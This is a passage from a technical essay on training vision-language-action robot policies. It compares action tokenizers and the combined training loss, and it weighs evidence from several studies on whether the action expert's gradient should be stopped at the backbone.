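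This is a large difference, but it comes from only four tasks and the company's own tokenizer. Pertsch and colleagues, however, found FAST as good as or better than a learned tokenizer, and in Shirai and colleagues' tests the learned VQ-VLA tokenizer reached 82.8% on full LIBERO data, almost ten points below FAST. In both studies the tokens controlled the robot. A tokenizer may well provide a good training signal without being the best at reproducing fine movement, and learned tokenizers also differ a lot from one another.

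Driess and colleagues tested whether tokens used only for training need to be sophisticated. They replaced FAST with simple binning in their table-clearing experiment and kept everything else the same. This policy did better than one trained on continuous actions alone, but worse than one trained with FAST. Keeping only every fifth binned command worked better than keeping them all, which fits Pertsch and colleagues' point about redundant tokens.

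*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports a similar difference between training on action tokens and using them for control. With a new GR00T-style continuous head, a vision-language model did slightly better if it had first learned to predict FAST tokens. The token-trained model did much worse when it kept generating FAST tokens to control the robot. The paper concludes that models learn the coarse structure of actions from tokens, but that the tokens lose fine timing and amplitude.

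### The combined loss

In the π0.5 paper, Black and colleagues add the two kinds of error together. For a training example that includes subtask text s, action tokens z and a continuous chunk a, the loss is

L = −log p(s) − log p(z | s) + α‖(ω − a) − f‖²

averaged over the recordings, the noise and the times τ. The first two terms are cross-entropy, which is low when the language head gives the recorded tokens a high probability. Black and colleagues write them as one term because the same head predicts words and action tokens. The weight α balances the flow loss against the rest, and is zero in the first training stage, before the model has an action expert.

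Each term in the loss compares one output with a recording. No term compares the text the policy would write with the motion it would carry out, and training never generates either. Training gives the language head the recorded words so far and scores its prediction of the next one. It gives the action expert a single mixture of noise and recorded movement, rather than a chunk the expert has produced in ten steps.

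In the two-cup case, if the expert doesn't read the text, the written word and the reach are sampled independently and disagree half the time. Suppose an engineer changes only the sampling, so that one shared random number picks both the word and the starting noise. Text and motion then always agree, but the loss is exactly the same. It depends on each output's probabilities and predictions separately, so training can't favor the second policy over the first.

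The loss can still encourage agreement indirectly if the expert reads the recorded text. When x is pure noise, an expert without the text can do no better than guess 0 for the action, so its expected squared error is 1. If it reads the word and the word always matches the recorded cup, the error falls to 0. By τ = 0.7, the expert can identify the cup from the mixture alone 99% of the time, so the word adds almost nothing. The loss therefore rewards using the text mostly at the noisiest mixtures, which π0 samples more often.

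This pressure disappears when the images already show the target. If the gripper in a recording is halfway to the left cup, an expert can predict the rest of the movement without using the text. A policy trained mostly on such moments could learn to ignore its text, and its loss would barely increase.

Other systems also train on a sum of several losses. Wall-OSS-0.5 adds a flow loss to cross-entropy on action tokens and on image-and-text data. The winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a household-robot competition, combines losses for continuous actions, FAST tokens and the current stage of the task (*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, 2025). The stage loss compares the predicted stage with the recording, not with the motion the policy produces.

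A few designs compare language with movement. *Pelican-VLA 0.5* (2026) adds a contrastive loss that makes the representation of each trajectory similar to that of its own instruction and dissimilar to those of the other instructions in the batch. *Alignment-Guided Flow Transformer for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Learning* (2026) adds contrastive losses between text and action, image and action, and text and image. Using all three gave the highest success rate, 75.2%, and the two losses involving actions contributed more than the one between text and image. These losses could well improve instruction following, but they use text from the training data rather than text the policy generates, so a policy that writes "left cup" and reaches right incurs no penalty.

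*RoboAlign* (2026) comes closer, because its reinforcement learning samples the model's own written reasoning along with the answer that follows, using FAST tokens for actions. The reward depends on the format and on the answer's accuracy, so reasoning that leads to correct actions becomes more likely. But if the model reasons about the left cup, then writes tokens for the right cup, and the recorded motion also goes to the right cup, the reward doesn't penalize the contradiction.

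### The motion output that the robot doesn't execute

The action tokens are much more closely tied to the text than the action expert's motion output is. They come from the same weights and language head as the text, and they can attend to any subtask text generated before them. But in π0.5 and most related models, the action expert's output controls the arm.

The attention mask also stops the two motion outputs from attending to each other. *FineART* (2026) uses this mutual masking whether or not a stop-gradient protects the backbone, and Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) note in *π\*0.6* that their model predicts discrete and continuous actions independently. Driess and colleagues compared their model with HybridVLA, in which the action tokens can attend to the continuous actions, and found that HybridVLA did much worse at putting items in a drawer. They attribute the gap to HybridVLA's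 mask, but HybridVLA also used simple binning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the mask's effect.

A policy can thus have three outputs for the same moment. The language head might output "left cup" and assign high probability to tokens for a leftward reach, while the expert's starting noise leads it to generate a reach toward the cup on the right. A low loss on the action tokens shows that the backbone has learned to predict the recorded movements, but the expert may still generate a different movement from the one the backbone predicts.

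Engineers could decode the tokens anyway and compare them with the chunk before the arm moves. This would catch some cases where the policy hasn't settled on a target, but it would be slow, because π0-FAST takes longer to generate the tokens for a chunk than the half second or less that π0.7 spends on each chunk at 50 Hz. The check would also miss any case where the tokens and the chunk agree but don't match the words.

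## Stopping the action expert's gradient

The gradient from the action expert's part of the combined loss also changes the backbone unless something blocks it. In May 2025, Driess and colleagues proposed knowledge insulation, which blocks it with a stop-gradient and trains the backbone only on text and action tokens. They worried mainly about the start of training, when the backbone already holds what it learned from web-scale data but the expert's weights are random.

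### A random expert and a trained backbone

The problem shows up even if each part is reduced to one number. The backbone has a single weight w and turns an input x into an activation h = wx. The expert has a single weight v and predicts the motion vh. The recorded motion is 1. The squared error and its gradient on w are

L = (vwx − 1)²

∂L/∂w = 2(vwx − 1) · vx

Let w = x = 1. If the expert starts at v = 0.1, the gradient on w is 2 × (−0.9) × 0.1 = −0.18, so gradient descent raises w. If it starts at v = −0.1, the gradient is 2 × (−1.1) × (−0.1) = +0.22, so gradient descent lowers w. The input, the recording and the initial backbone are the same in both cases, so the direction of the backbone's update depends only on the sign of the expert's random starting value.

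The text changes with it, because the language head takes the same h as input. If the head writes "plate" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2h)), that probability is 88.1% at h = 1. One training step of size 0.1 changes it to 88.5% in the first case and 87.6% in the second, though neither change came from text in the training data.

In this example the push in the wrong direction is brief, because the same error changes v about ten times as fast as it changes w, so a negative v soon turns positive. With very small steps, both runs end at w ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The backbone has still drifted, raising the probability of "plate" to 92.7%, even though the expert could have matched the recording by moving only v to 1. If training also included text examples that put "plate" at 88.1%, they would pull w back to 1, and v would settle at 1. A real backbone has billions of weights, and it's much less clear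 that text examples would repair everything the expert's errors disturb.

### The stop-gradient inside attention

In π0 and its successors, the expert and the backbone meet only in the attention layers, so that is where Driess and colleagues put the stop-gradient, written sg. Write b for the backbone's positions and a for the expert's. The expert's queries are matched against two sets of keys:

scores = [Qₐ · sg(K_b)ᵀ , Qₐ · Kₐᵀ]

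A softmax over these scores (plus the attention mask) gives the weights P_ab on the backbone's positions and P_aa on the expert's own. The expert's attention output is

Eₐ = P_ab · sg(V_b) + P_aa · Vₐ

The backbone's output is P_bb · V_b, as before, since the mask already keeps it from reading the expert.

The flow loss can depend on a backbone weight θ only through the keys and values that the expert reads. By the chain rule, each layer contributes

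∂L_flow/∂θ = ∂L_flow/∂sg(K_b) · ∂sg(K_b)/∂K_b · ∂K_b/∂θ + (the same product for V_b)

The stop-gradient sets the middle factor to zero, so the whole gradient is zero. The forward pass doesn't change, because sg(K_b) contains the same numbers as K_b. In the one-number example, the expert predicts v · sg(h). Its own weight, v, still receives a gradient of −1.8 and rises to 1, while w doesn't change.

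The stop-gradient affects a running robot only through the weights that training produces. Two policies with the same weights produce the same motion whether or not their training code contains the stop.

### Why the backbone must also learn action tokens

Used alone, stopping the gradient would leave the backbone with no training signal from robot motion. If the pretrained activations identify the plate but don't encode the height of its rim to within a centimetre, the expert can't recover that height. Grasping errors would train the backbone to encode it if the gradient were open, so when the gradient is stopped, another training signal has to do this.

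Predicting action tokens teaches the backbone to represent what the expert needs. To predict the tokens for a successful grasp, the backbone has to represent the height of the rim, and the expert can then use that information. Driess and colleagues consider stopping the expert's gradient sensible only if the backbone also learns to predict actions directly. The backbone predicts the tokens through its already trained language head, and according to Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025), their cross-entropy loss interferes much less with pretrained knowledge than the expert's loss does.

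The main designs differ in which losses reach the backbone:

| Design | Text loss | Action-token loss | Flow loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | No | No | Yes |
| Joint training without a stop | Yes, if the data include text | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge insulation | Yes, if the data include text | Yes | No |
| Frozen backbone | No | No | No |

### The May 2025 experiments

Driess and colleagues ran each policy for ten episodes on each of their own real-robot tasks. In one task, a single arm opened a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen, put three objects in it and closed it. In another, an arm cleared 12 objects from a table, following commands about what to pick up and sorting trash from dishes. A two-armed robot folded shirts, and a mobile robot made beds and put away dishes, laundry and other household items in rooms that were not in its training data.

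The most useful baseline is joint training, which uses the same model but doesn't stop the gradient. Comparing with π0 is less informative because π0 also lacks action tokens.

On the drawer task, the insulated policy scored highest. The jointly trained policy and π0 both had trouble following the instruction. π0-FAST, which has no action expert, followed instructions well but moved slowly and often failed to open the drawer. If the first p-value on each of Physical Intelligence's charts compares insulation with joint training, as its position suggests, the difference has p = 0.049 for the drawer task and p = 0.083 for the shirt task. These results are suggestive, but ten episodes per policy are too few to be conclusive.

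On table clearing, jointly trained policies did well when they learned from a single type of robot, but fell behind in task completion when they learned from a mixture of 12 robot configurations. Stopping the gradient also mattered less for instruction following when the training data included captions and questions from the web. Jointly trained policies then followed instructions well too, as the one-number example would suggest.

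In the clearest failure, π0 was told to put away a spoon but grasped a piece of trash. Physical Intelligence hypothesizes that the action expert's gradients disrupt how the backbone processes language, so the policy first learns other correlations, such as which object people usually pick up in a similar scene.

Driess and colleagues gave π0 the robot's joint angles in the same formats as the insulated model, and π0 still did worse, so the input format doesn't explain the gap. They also adapted Transfusion, in which the backbone's own weights generate the continuous actions and only small input and output layers are new. The adapted model followed instructions better than π0, even though its action loss trains the backbone directly. This fits the idea that the damage comes from a large set of randomly initialized weights between the loss and the backbone, rather than from continuous actions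 themselves.

π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to perform similarly on table clearing. On Physical Intelligence's chart, this is 1.2 million steps against 160,000. The stop probably deserves little of the credit. π0-FAST learned just as quickly as the insulated model, and it has no expert to insulate against, so the speed seems to come from the action tokens. *FineART* nevertheless attributes the 7.5-fold gain to insulating the backbone.

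Training on both kinds of action costs about 20% more compute, which the faster learning more than repays in comparison with π0.

The results on public benchmarks were less impressive. On the DROID tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and π0-FAST scored 0.45, each ±0.09, so the ranges overlap. In the LIBERO simulations, the insulated model set records on two of the five suites, with 98.0% on LIBERO-Spatial and 96.0% on LIBERO-90. But on LIBERO-10, the suite of long tasks, it reached 85.8%, hardly better than π0's 85.2% and well below the 94.5% of OpenVLA-OFT, which predicts a whole chunk of actions in parallel. None of these benchmark comparisons includes joint training, so they are weak evidence of what stopping the gradient does.

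Driess and colleagues acknowledge that instruction following is "still far from perfect" with their method. They think correlations in the training data sometimes lead the model to ignore instructions. Stopping the gradient keeps the action expert's errors from damaging the backbone's language ability, but it doesn't force the expert to use that ability.

### Frozen backbones

The simplest way to protect a backbone is to freeze all its weights. When Driess and colleagues tried this, the policy scored 0% on folding shirts and wasn't viable on the drawer task.

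Two weeks after their announcement, NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025) reported the opposite. The model keeps its VLM frozen throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. NVIDIA tested it on a real GR-1 humanoid by placing two fruits on a table and instructing the robot to put one of them on a plate.

| | GR00T N1 | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction | 46.6% | 93.3% |
| Completed the task | 43.3% | 83.0% |

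GR00T N1 chose the correct fruit about half the time, no better than a robot that ignored the instruction and picked at random. It handled the fruit well, though. Assuming that success required the correct fruit, N1 completed 93% of the attempts in which it chose correctly and N1.5 completed 89%, so the whole improvement came from choosing the right fruit more often.

It's hard to know how much of this came from freezing, because N1.5 also had a newer VLM that NVIDIA tuned to locate objects from descriptions, a simpler connection between the vision encoder and the language model, an extra loss that aligns the model with representations of future images, and more varied training data. NVIDIA reports that freezing the VLM and changing the connection "greatly improved language following". But in its closing discussion, NVIDIA attributes the model's overall gains to the better VLM, the extra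 loss and the new data, and leaves out freezing.

In one test, NVIDIA trained both architectures from scratch on two simulated benchmarks that require following instructions. The success rate rose from 52.8% to 93.2% on one and from 36.4% to 54.4% on the other. Training from scratch rules out the new pretraining data as the cause of those gains, but the new VLM could still explain them.

One possible reason freezing failed in one laboratory and worked in the other is what the frozen model already represented. Choosing between an apple and an orange requires linking a word to a region of the image, which NVIDIA had tuned its VLM to do. Folding a shirt requires knowing where the hem is, and training on captions and questions rarely requires a model to encode that position precisely.

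The size of the action module may matter too. GR00T N1's is almost three times as large as the expert that Driess and colleagues used, and a larger module can do more processing on activations that weren't built for control. GR00T also sends the robot's joint angles straight to the action module. The frozen policy in the shirt test may instead have received them as text in the prompt, as the main insulated model did, in which case its expert had to infer the arm's position from a language model's representation of a string of numbers. No published test has compared the two action modules on the same frozen VLM, so these explanations remain guesses.

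### Later evidence

*FineART* tests the gradient stop more directly on real robots. Its policy starts from the released π0.5 weights and trains for another 300,000 steps on two-armed household tasks. The researchers trained four versions, covering every combination of with or without the stop and with or without subtask text, and ran each version 150 times across six tasks.

| | Without the stop | With the stop |
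|---|---|---|
| Without subtask training | 17.3% | 26.0% |
| With subtask training | 24.7% | 28.0% |

Stopping the gradient raised the average in both rows, but each average has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The 8.7-point gain is a little under two standard errors of the difference, and the 3.3-point gain could easily be noise. *FineART* concludes that both ingredients are necessary for keeping pretrained knowledge, which is a stronger claim than these results support. If the effect is real, random starting weights probably don't explain it, because the released π0.5 includes an already trained expert. In that case, an expert's gradient might do some harm even after the first phase of training.

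In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) used knowledge insulation in a policy for laboratory work such as pouring liquids and heating beakers. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter VLM on action tokens for 100,000 steps, then attached an expert that reads the VLM through cross-attention, with a stop-gradient on what it reads. The recipe can therefore be used with a layout closer to GR00T's. Their policy averaged 71.1% success on a simulated laboratory benchmark, ahead of eight other policies.

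This is weak evidence for stopping the gradient. Ren and colleagues write that letting the flow loss train the VLM made its representations less reliable, but they give no scores with and without the stop. They also trained their policy on a large set of simulated laboratory demonstrations they had built. The runner-up, π0, does not stop this gradient, yet it scored 63.3% and beat π0.5 by almost 11 points.

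The most striking results come from a study of a different kind of output. In *Wiring Matters*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) added an affordance head to a π0-style policy. The head reads the backbone's activations and produces a heatmap of where the gripper will next make contact. A small learned connection feeds one of the head's internal features to the action expert. The researchers compared versions in which the heatmap's loss could change the backbone with versions in which it couldn't. The Goal column gives results on the LIBERO suite that depends most on understanding the instruction.

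| | Goal | Average of four suites |
|---|---|---|
| No affordance head | 90.6% | 93.1% |
| Head without a stop | 62.0% | 85.5% |
| Head with a stop, best version | 96.2% | 96.2% |

Without the gradient stop, the policy still succeeded on 100% of the Object suite, so it could still handle objects. Performance dropped mainly where the instruction mattered most. An and colleagues conclude that the heatmap's gradient weakens the link between the instruction and the scene.

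The evidence is from simulation with one random seed, and the run without the stop used a preliminary configuration. More importantly, the stop in this study blocks only the heatmap's loss. The action expert's flow loss trains the backbone in every version, including the one that reached 96.2%. The study is good evidence that the gradient from a newly attached output can damage instruction following. It also shows that, at least in LIBERO, a policy can follow instructions very well when the action expert's gradient reaches the backbone.

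The head's heatmaps in the same study are a close parallel to written text. When the connection from the head to the expert started at zero, the heatmaps accurately showed where the gripper would go but had almost no influence on its motion. The connection stayed very weak, and setting the head's contribution to zero at run time made no difference to success. When the connection started from random values, the same intervention reduced success on the Goal suite by 28 points in preliminary experiments.

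### Which versions of π0.5 have the stop

The name π0.5 covers models with different training recipes. In the April 2025 paper, Black and colleagues train the backbone on discrete tokens for 280,000 steps. They then attach an expert with random weights and train both together for 80,000 more steps, weighting the flow loss by α = 10. They keep training on text in this second stage so the model can still write it. They don't mention a stop-gradient in the description of the method or the technical appendix. They do write in the appendix that information flows only from the VLM to the expert, but they are describing the attention mask.

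In that paper, Black and colleagues also trained a version of π0 on both action tokens and continuous actions, using the same combined loss and no web data. It followed instructions much more often than π0 and only slightly less often than π0.5. They attribute the improvement over π0 to the action tokens. This complicates the case for stopping the expert's gradient, because action tokens may recover much of the lost instruction following even when that gradient still reaches the backbone. However, Driess and colleagues found that joint training led to poor instruction following on their drawer task.

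Physical Intelligence made the gradient stop explicit a month later, in a model it calls "π0.5 + KI", for knowledge insulation. The company describes knowledge insulation as formalizing the method it used for π0.5, with a new single-stage recipe. According to *openpi*, the company's public code repository, the π0.5 weights that outside developers download were trained with knowledge insulation.

Fine-tuning may undo this protection. The repository supports only the flow-matching output for π0.5, and so does the version in LeRobot, a popular open-source library, according to its *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*. *FineART* had to add the stop to the LeRobot version. Without action tokens, stopping the gradient would leave the backbone with nothing to learn from, so developers who fine-tune the whole model with this code presumably let the expert's gradient into the backbone again. In a robot described as running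 π0.5, the expert's errors may therefore have changed the backbone during fine-tuning.

### What insulation does for text-motion divergence

Knowledge insulation removes the shared gradient that links text and motion but keeps the shared activations. This could indirectly make divergence less common. If the policy generates "pick up the plate" and the action expert conditions on those words, the expert gets a better signal from a backbone that still represents "plate" clearly.

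But insulation adds no loss term that trains the backbone to make its text match the expert's motion. If the expert keeps reaching for the cup after the policy writes "plate", the resulting error updates only the expert, so the language head isn't trained to correct its description.

Suppose the backbone's activations contain both the object the person named and the object nearest the gripper, and that these are the same object in 95% of the recordings. The language head learns to write the named object, while the expert learns to reach for the nearest one. In the other 5% of scenes, the policy writes the right word but reaches for the wrong object, even though stopping the gradient has protected the backbone as intended. The flow loss penalizes the expert for those scenes, but the training signal to correct the error is weak because the error is rare.

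Removing the stop-gradient wouldn't directly fix the divergence between text and motion. The action expert's gradient would then train the backbone to produce activations that make the recorded motion easier to predict. That might lead both outputs to rely on the same features, or it might just make the text worse.

Better instruction following can make divergence more frequent. Suppose a person asks for the spoon. A policy with a damaged backbone might write "pick up the trash" and grasp the trash, so its text matches its motion even though both are wrong. If insulation repairs the text but the expert still grasps the trash, the policy now writes "pick up the spoon" and its text no longer matches its motion.

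The experiments can't show how often either outcome occurs. Driess and colleagues and NVIDIA scored whether the robot followed a person's command. An and colleagues scored task success, as did Ren and colleagues. Some of the *FineART* policies wrote their own subtasks, but *FineART* compared policies with and without the gradient stop by how many tasks and stages they completed, not by how often the arm carried out the subtask the policy had just written.

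## The case for letting the gradient through

Driess and colleagues stopped the gradient to protect the backbone from the action expert's errors. In 2026, several groups reported that robots often perform better when the expert's gradient reaches the backbone. Policies trained this way have an open gradient, meaning the flow loss can change the backbone's weights as well as the expert's.

### Four strategies on the same robots

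The company X Square Robot reports the most direct comparison on real robots in its *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*. Its researchers trained four versions of one policy for 70,000 steps each, starting from a pretrained VLM and an untrained expert, and included image-and-text data in the training of all four. They then measured average progress on five tasks, giving partial credit for completed steps.

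| Strategy | Action-token loss | Flow loss reaches the backbone | Task progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full co-training | Yes | Yes | 57.0% |
| Stop, then co-training | Yes | Only in the second phase | 49.6% |
| Flow only | No | Yes | 36.6% |
| Stop-gradient | Yes | No | 31.9% |

The stop-gradient policy came last on all five tasks. Its flow loss fell more slowly than the fully co-trained policy's and ended higher, so its expert had learned the recorded movements less well. With ten trials per task, its 25-point gap behind the fully co-trained policy is unlikely to be due to chance, but its 5-point gap behind the flow-only policy could be.

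The stop gained very little in return. Question-answering scores were close together for all four versions, with the stop-gradient policy only marginally ahead.

The finished Wall-OSS-0.5 model, trained with an open gradient, lost some general ability. Compared with the original VLM, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 44.2% on questions about real-world photographs, but rose from 9.0% to 30.8% on locating objects in the robot's camera view. X Square Robot attributes the decline to specialization and reports that in pilot runs the action-token loss could substantially lower such scores. If that's right, a stop-gradient wouldn't have prevented the decline, because knowledge insulation also trains the backbone on action tokens. The company didn't test this by training an insulated version of the finished model.

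### Five percent of the update

X Square Robot also measured how much each loss changed the backbone. After the early part of training, flow matching supplied only about 5% of the update, and the losses on action tokens and on image-and-text data supplied the rest. The gradients from flow matching and action tokens were partly aligned. The image-and-text gradient was nearly perpendicular to both, so it neither helped nor opposed them much.

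Blocking 5% of the update could lower performance by 25 points because the size of a contribution doesn't measure how useful it is. Suppose that at each step the token and text losses move one group of weights by 19 units, and the flow loss moves a different group by 1 unit. The flow loss supplies 5% of the movement, but blocking it leaves the second group where it started. Those weights might encode details that action tokens round away, such as the last few millimetres of a gripper's height. The real gradients overlap more than they do in this example.

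The flow loss might also have mattered mostly at the start of training, when its share was larger. The two-phase strategy is evidence against this, because it blocked the flow loss at first and still ended at 49.6%, regaining about 18 of the 25 points after the researchers removed the stop.

The 5% figure depends on how heavily the engineers weight each loss, so it isn't a fixed property of flow matching. X Square Robot also tested only a 3-billion-parameter backbone.

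### Other failures behind a stop-gradient

The largest reported drop in success rate from stopping the gradient comes from simulation. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) built VLAFlow, a framework for comparing training methods on about 5,000 hours of robot data with a π0-style policy. In one method, the backbone learns to write a templated description of each action chunk while the expert learns the chunk itself. On the standard LIBERO tasks, this policy succeeded 97.2% of the time when the expert's gradient reached the backbone and 96.3% when it was stopped. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, wording and other conditions, the success rates without further training were 72.3% and 45.8%, respectively.

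In the same framework, a policy with no robot pretraining scored 59.9% on LIBERO-Plus, so the stop-gradient policy did worse than if it had skipped pretraining. A third policy, pretrained only on actions with its backbone frozen, scored 74.9%. Freezing also blocks the expert's gradient, so blocking can't explain the collapse by itself. The problem may instead be what the backbone learned while the gradient was blocked. It was trained only on templated descriptions, without ordinary image-and-text data to preserve its other abilities or the FAST tokens that Driess and colleagues used, so the result is a poor test of knowledge insulation as they proposed it.

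Tu, Shukla and colleagues (2026) ran into a different problem with *SG-VLA*, a policy for a simulated household robot that drives and moves its arm. The flow loss failed to converge when they trained the expert alongside the backbone, even though a stop-gradient kept the loss from changing the backbone. The loss converged only after they froze the backbone and trained the expert alone.

One possible explanation is that the token loss kept changing the activations the expert was learning to use. Suppose the expert multiplies an activation h by its own weight v, and the correct output is 1. At h = 1, the expert learns v = 1. If the token loss then moves h to 1.2, the output becomes 1.2 and the expert has to adjust again. With an open gradient, the expert's error would also pull h back. But Tu and colleagues solved the problem with more isolation, so their result is evidence against training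 both parts at once behind a stop, not evidence for an open gradient. They also found that untrained decoders for tasks such as locating objects produced large, noisy gradients that hurt the backbone, so they blocked those gradients until the decoders had learned to use the backbone's activations.

### How the connector changes the result

The effect of an open gradient also depends on how the expert reads the backbone. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) attached the same 42-million-parameter action head to a 4-billion-parameter VLM in three ways. They tested each policy 50 times on each of three real-robot tasks: throwing bottles into a bin, loading a dish rack and turning mugs upright.

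| Connector | Gradient | FAST tokens | Average progress | Complete success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | Open | No | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Cross-attention | Stopped | Yes | 32.6% | 3.6% |
| Pooled summary | Open | No | 61.4% | 32.8% |

With cross-attention, the action head can read the VLM's final activations at every position. The pooled connector first compresses them into eight vectors of 512 numbers each. These 4,096 numbers then control how each layer of the action head scales and shifts its activations, a method called adaptive layer normalization.

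The first two rows fit Driess and colleagues' results, since the insulated policy with action tokens beat the policy with an open gradient and no tokens. But the pooled policy, which also had an open gradient, did far better than either. The size of the untrained head can't explain the difference, because all three policies used the same head. Allshire and colleagues conclude that a suitable interface can make these gradients compatible with the VLM's features. Pooling may help by averaging out noise before it reaches the individual positions, though they didn't test this.

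They also describe a way to reduce that noise with little extra computation. The backbone runs once for each training example, the action head trains on several independent noise samples, and the average of their gradients reaches the backbone. Using eight samples instead of one lengthened a training step from 1.346 to 1.366 seconds.

The insulated policy also gained action tokens, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of stopping the gradient. No policy combined the pooled connector with a stopped gradient. The researchers did find that policies with a frozen backbone consistently performed poorly.

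### Pretraining the expert

If the trouble comes from an untrained expert, engineers could train the expert before letting its gradient through. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that random starting weights are harmful because robot data contain so little language. A recording may have hundreds of camera frames but only one instruction. An untrained expert can reduce its loss by predicting the movement from the images alone, and its gradient then pushes the backbone to support that shortcut.

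The researchers first trained the expert to predict actions from images, with the backbone frozen and every instruction hidden. They then added new layers to the expert, gave it the instructions, and trained it further. They tested their method on a simulated pick-and-place task with new objects, containers and surroundings.

| Expert at the start | Backbone | Unseen object | Unseen container | Unseen object and environment |
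|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Gradient stopped | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Random | Gradient open | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| Pretrained | Gradient stopped | 74% | 90% | 62% |
| Pretrained | Gradient open | 84% | 92% | 58% |

On average across the three columns, pretraining the expert added 29 points with the gradient stopped and 26 with it open. Opening the gradient added only 6 points with a randomly initialized expert and 3 with a pretrained one, so most of the improvement came from pretraining the expert. These results support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that a stop-gradient isn't necessary for following new instructions, but they don't show that a stop-gradient does much harm.

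The stopped policies in this table differ from full knowledge insulation because their backbones appear to receive no training, on action tokens or anything else. The insulated π0.5, which had far more image-and-text training, scored 70%, 86% and 50% on the same columns.

On LIBERO-PRO, which moves objects or names a different target in the instruction, the pretrained expert averaged 27% with an open gradient, compared with 19% with the gradient stopped, 11% for π0.5 and zero for π0. All four scores are low, so pretraining the expert doesn't solve instruction following. The method also helped least in π-style layouts. Xu and colleagues think reading the VLM's unmodified features at every layer makes it harder for the expert to keep what it learned in the first stage.

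### Removing the harmful part of the gradient

*AEGIS* (Singh, 2026) proposes a compromise that blocks only the part of the expert's gradient that would disturb the backbone. Before robot training, the method runs the VLM on 3,000 visual questions and records the average and spread of each layer's activations. During robot training, it measures how far the activations have drifted from these values and computes a second gradient, r, whose descent direction would undo the drift.

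If the flow gradient g in some layer conflicts with r, meaning that g · r < 0, the program removes the conflicting part:

g ← g − (g · r / ‖r‖²) · r

If g = (10, −1) and r = (0, 1), then g · r = −1 and the corrected gradient is (10, 0). The update no longer increases the drift, at least for a very small step, and the correction removes only about 1% of the gradient's squared length.

In Singh's experiment the loss was smaller still. About 51% of layers were in conflict at any given step, but the correction removed only 0.62% of the gradient's squared length on average. Accuracy on a question-answering test called OK-VQA changed as follows:

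| Training | OK-VQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before robot training | 60.15% |
| Ordinary open gradient | 57.36% |
| Stop-gradient with FAST tokens | 59.61% |
| AEGIS | 60.23% |

None of these policies trained on questions alongside the robot data. The drop with an ordinary open gradient is good evidence that an unprotected backbone can forget, although the stop-gradient already prevented most of that drop. AEGIS also reduced the flow loss as fast as the ordinary open gradient did, while the stop-gradient policy's flow loss stayed higher. AEGIS's extra calculation made training about 40% slower.

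Singh didn't test the resulting policy on any robot tasks. Training lasted only 1,500 steps, and a low flow loss doesn't guarantee successful grasps. The correction also protects only each layer's average and spread. If the activations for "plate" and "cup" were swapped, these statistics could stay the same while every answer about plates and cups became wrong.

Singh prevented forgetting by removing just 0.62% of the gradient, but X Square Robot found that removing just 5% ruined the motion. These findings are compatible if the part of the gradient that damages question answering is mostly separate from the part that improves movement. Nobody has shown this by measuring both in the same policy.

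### Why the results conflict

The best attempt to untangle these results is *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (Hancock, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at NVIDIA, Princeton and Stanford. They separately varied whether the backbone learned action tokens and whether the expert's gradient reached it. They also varied which part trained first. Every version learned from image-and-text data.

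Their main experiments used a self-driving policy with a 2-billion-parameter VLM, trained for 300,000 steps. The table shows the policy's average progress along the route in 827 simulated scenes. A score of 1 would mean it completed every route.

| Training order | Tokens, stopped | Tokens, open | No tokens, stopped | No tokens, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts together | 0.600 | 0.703 | 0.425 | 0.601 |
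| Backbone first | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.555 | 0.587 |
| Expert first | 0.597 | 0.625 | 0.538 | 0.604 |

Stopping the gradient hurt performance in every row without action tokens. When action tokens were used, the harm depended on the training order and disappeared if the backbone was trained first. Hancock and colleagues suggest that action tokens and the expert's gradient can partly replace each other as ways of teaching the backbone about motion.

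They then trained two robot-arm policies, their own version of π0.5 and the openly released MolmoAct2, on both parts together and measured average progress on three simulated tasks.

| Training | π0.5 version | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|
| FAST tokens, stopped | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| FAST tokens, open | 30.7% | 24.3% |
| No FAST tokens, stopped | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| No FAST tokens, open | 32.9% | 36.5% |

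Whether the backbone has already learned actions explains part of the conflict. In the backbone-first row, stopping the gradient did no harm if the backbone had learned action tokens. The review *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) notes that the original π0.5 followed language better than π0, even though its expert's gradient reached the backbone. Its backbone had learned to predict action tokens before the expert was attached, so it may have been less vulnerable to the expert's errors. But prior learning can't explain why Driess and colleagues disagree with X Square Robot, because both trained the backbone to predict action tokens while training the expert.

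Training length probably contributes. X Square Robot trained for 70,000 steps, less than half the 160,000 that the insulated model took on Physical Intelligence's table-clearing chart. The high flow loss suggests that its policy with the gradient stopped had more to learn. However, Hancock and colleagues trained their arm policies for 300,000 to 400,000 steps and still found an advantage for the open gradient. With FAST tokens, the advantage was 11 points for the π0.5 version but only 2 for MolmoAct2, a difference too small to mean much with one training run per condition.

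Poor action tokens are a less convincing explanation. X Square Robot's own tokenizer beat FAST in its tests, yet its policy with the gradient stopped still did badly. Token quality may still matter elsewhere. In Hancock and colleagues' arm experiments, adding FAST tokens improved both stopped policies but lowered the scores of both open ones, most clearly for MolmoAct2. The driving experiments used different tokens, which helped in every comparison. A token loss can evidently supply a missing signal when the gradient is stopped but compete with a better signal when it's open.

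The studies also measured different abilities. In several tests, Driess and colleagues had the robot choose the object a person had named. Each of Hancock and colleagues' three arm environments used one fixed instruction, such as putting all the food in a bowl, so a policy could ignore the words and still do well. Allshire and colleagues' three tasks also gave the robot little reason to distinguish one instruction from another.

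### What insulation still has in its favor

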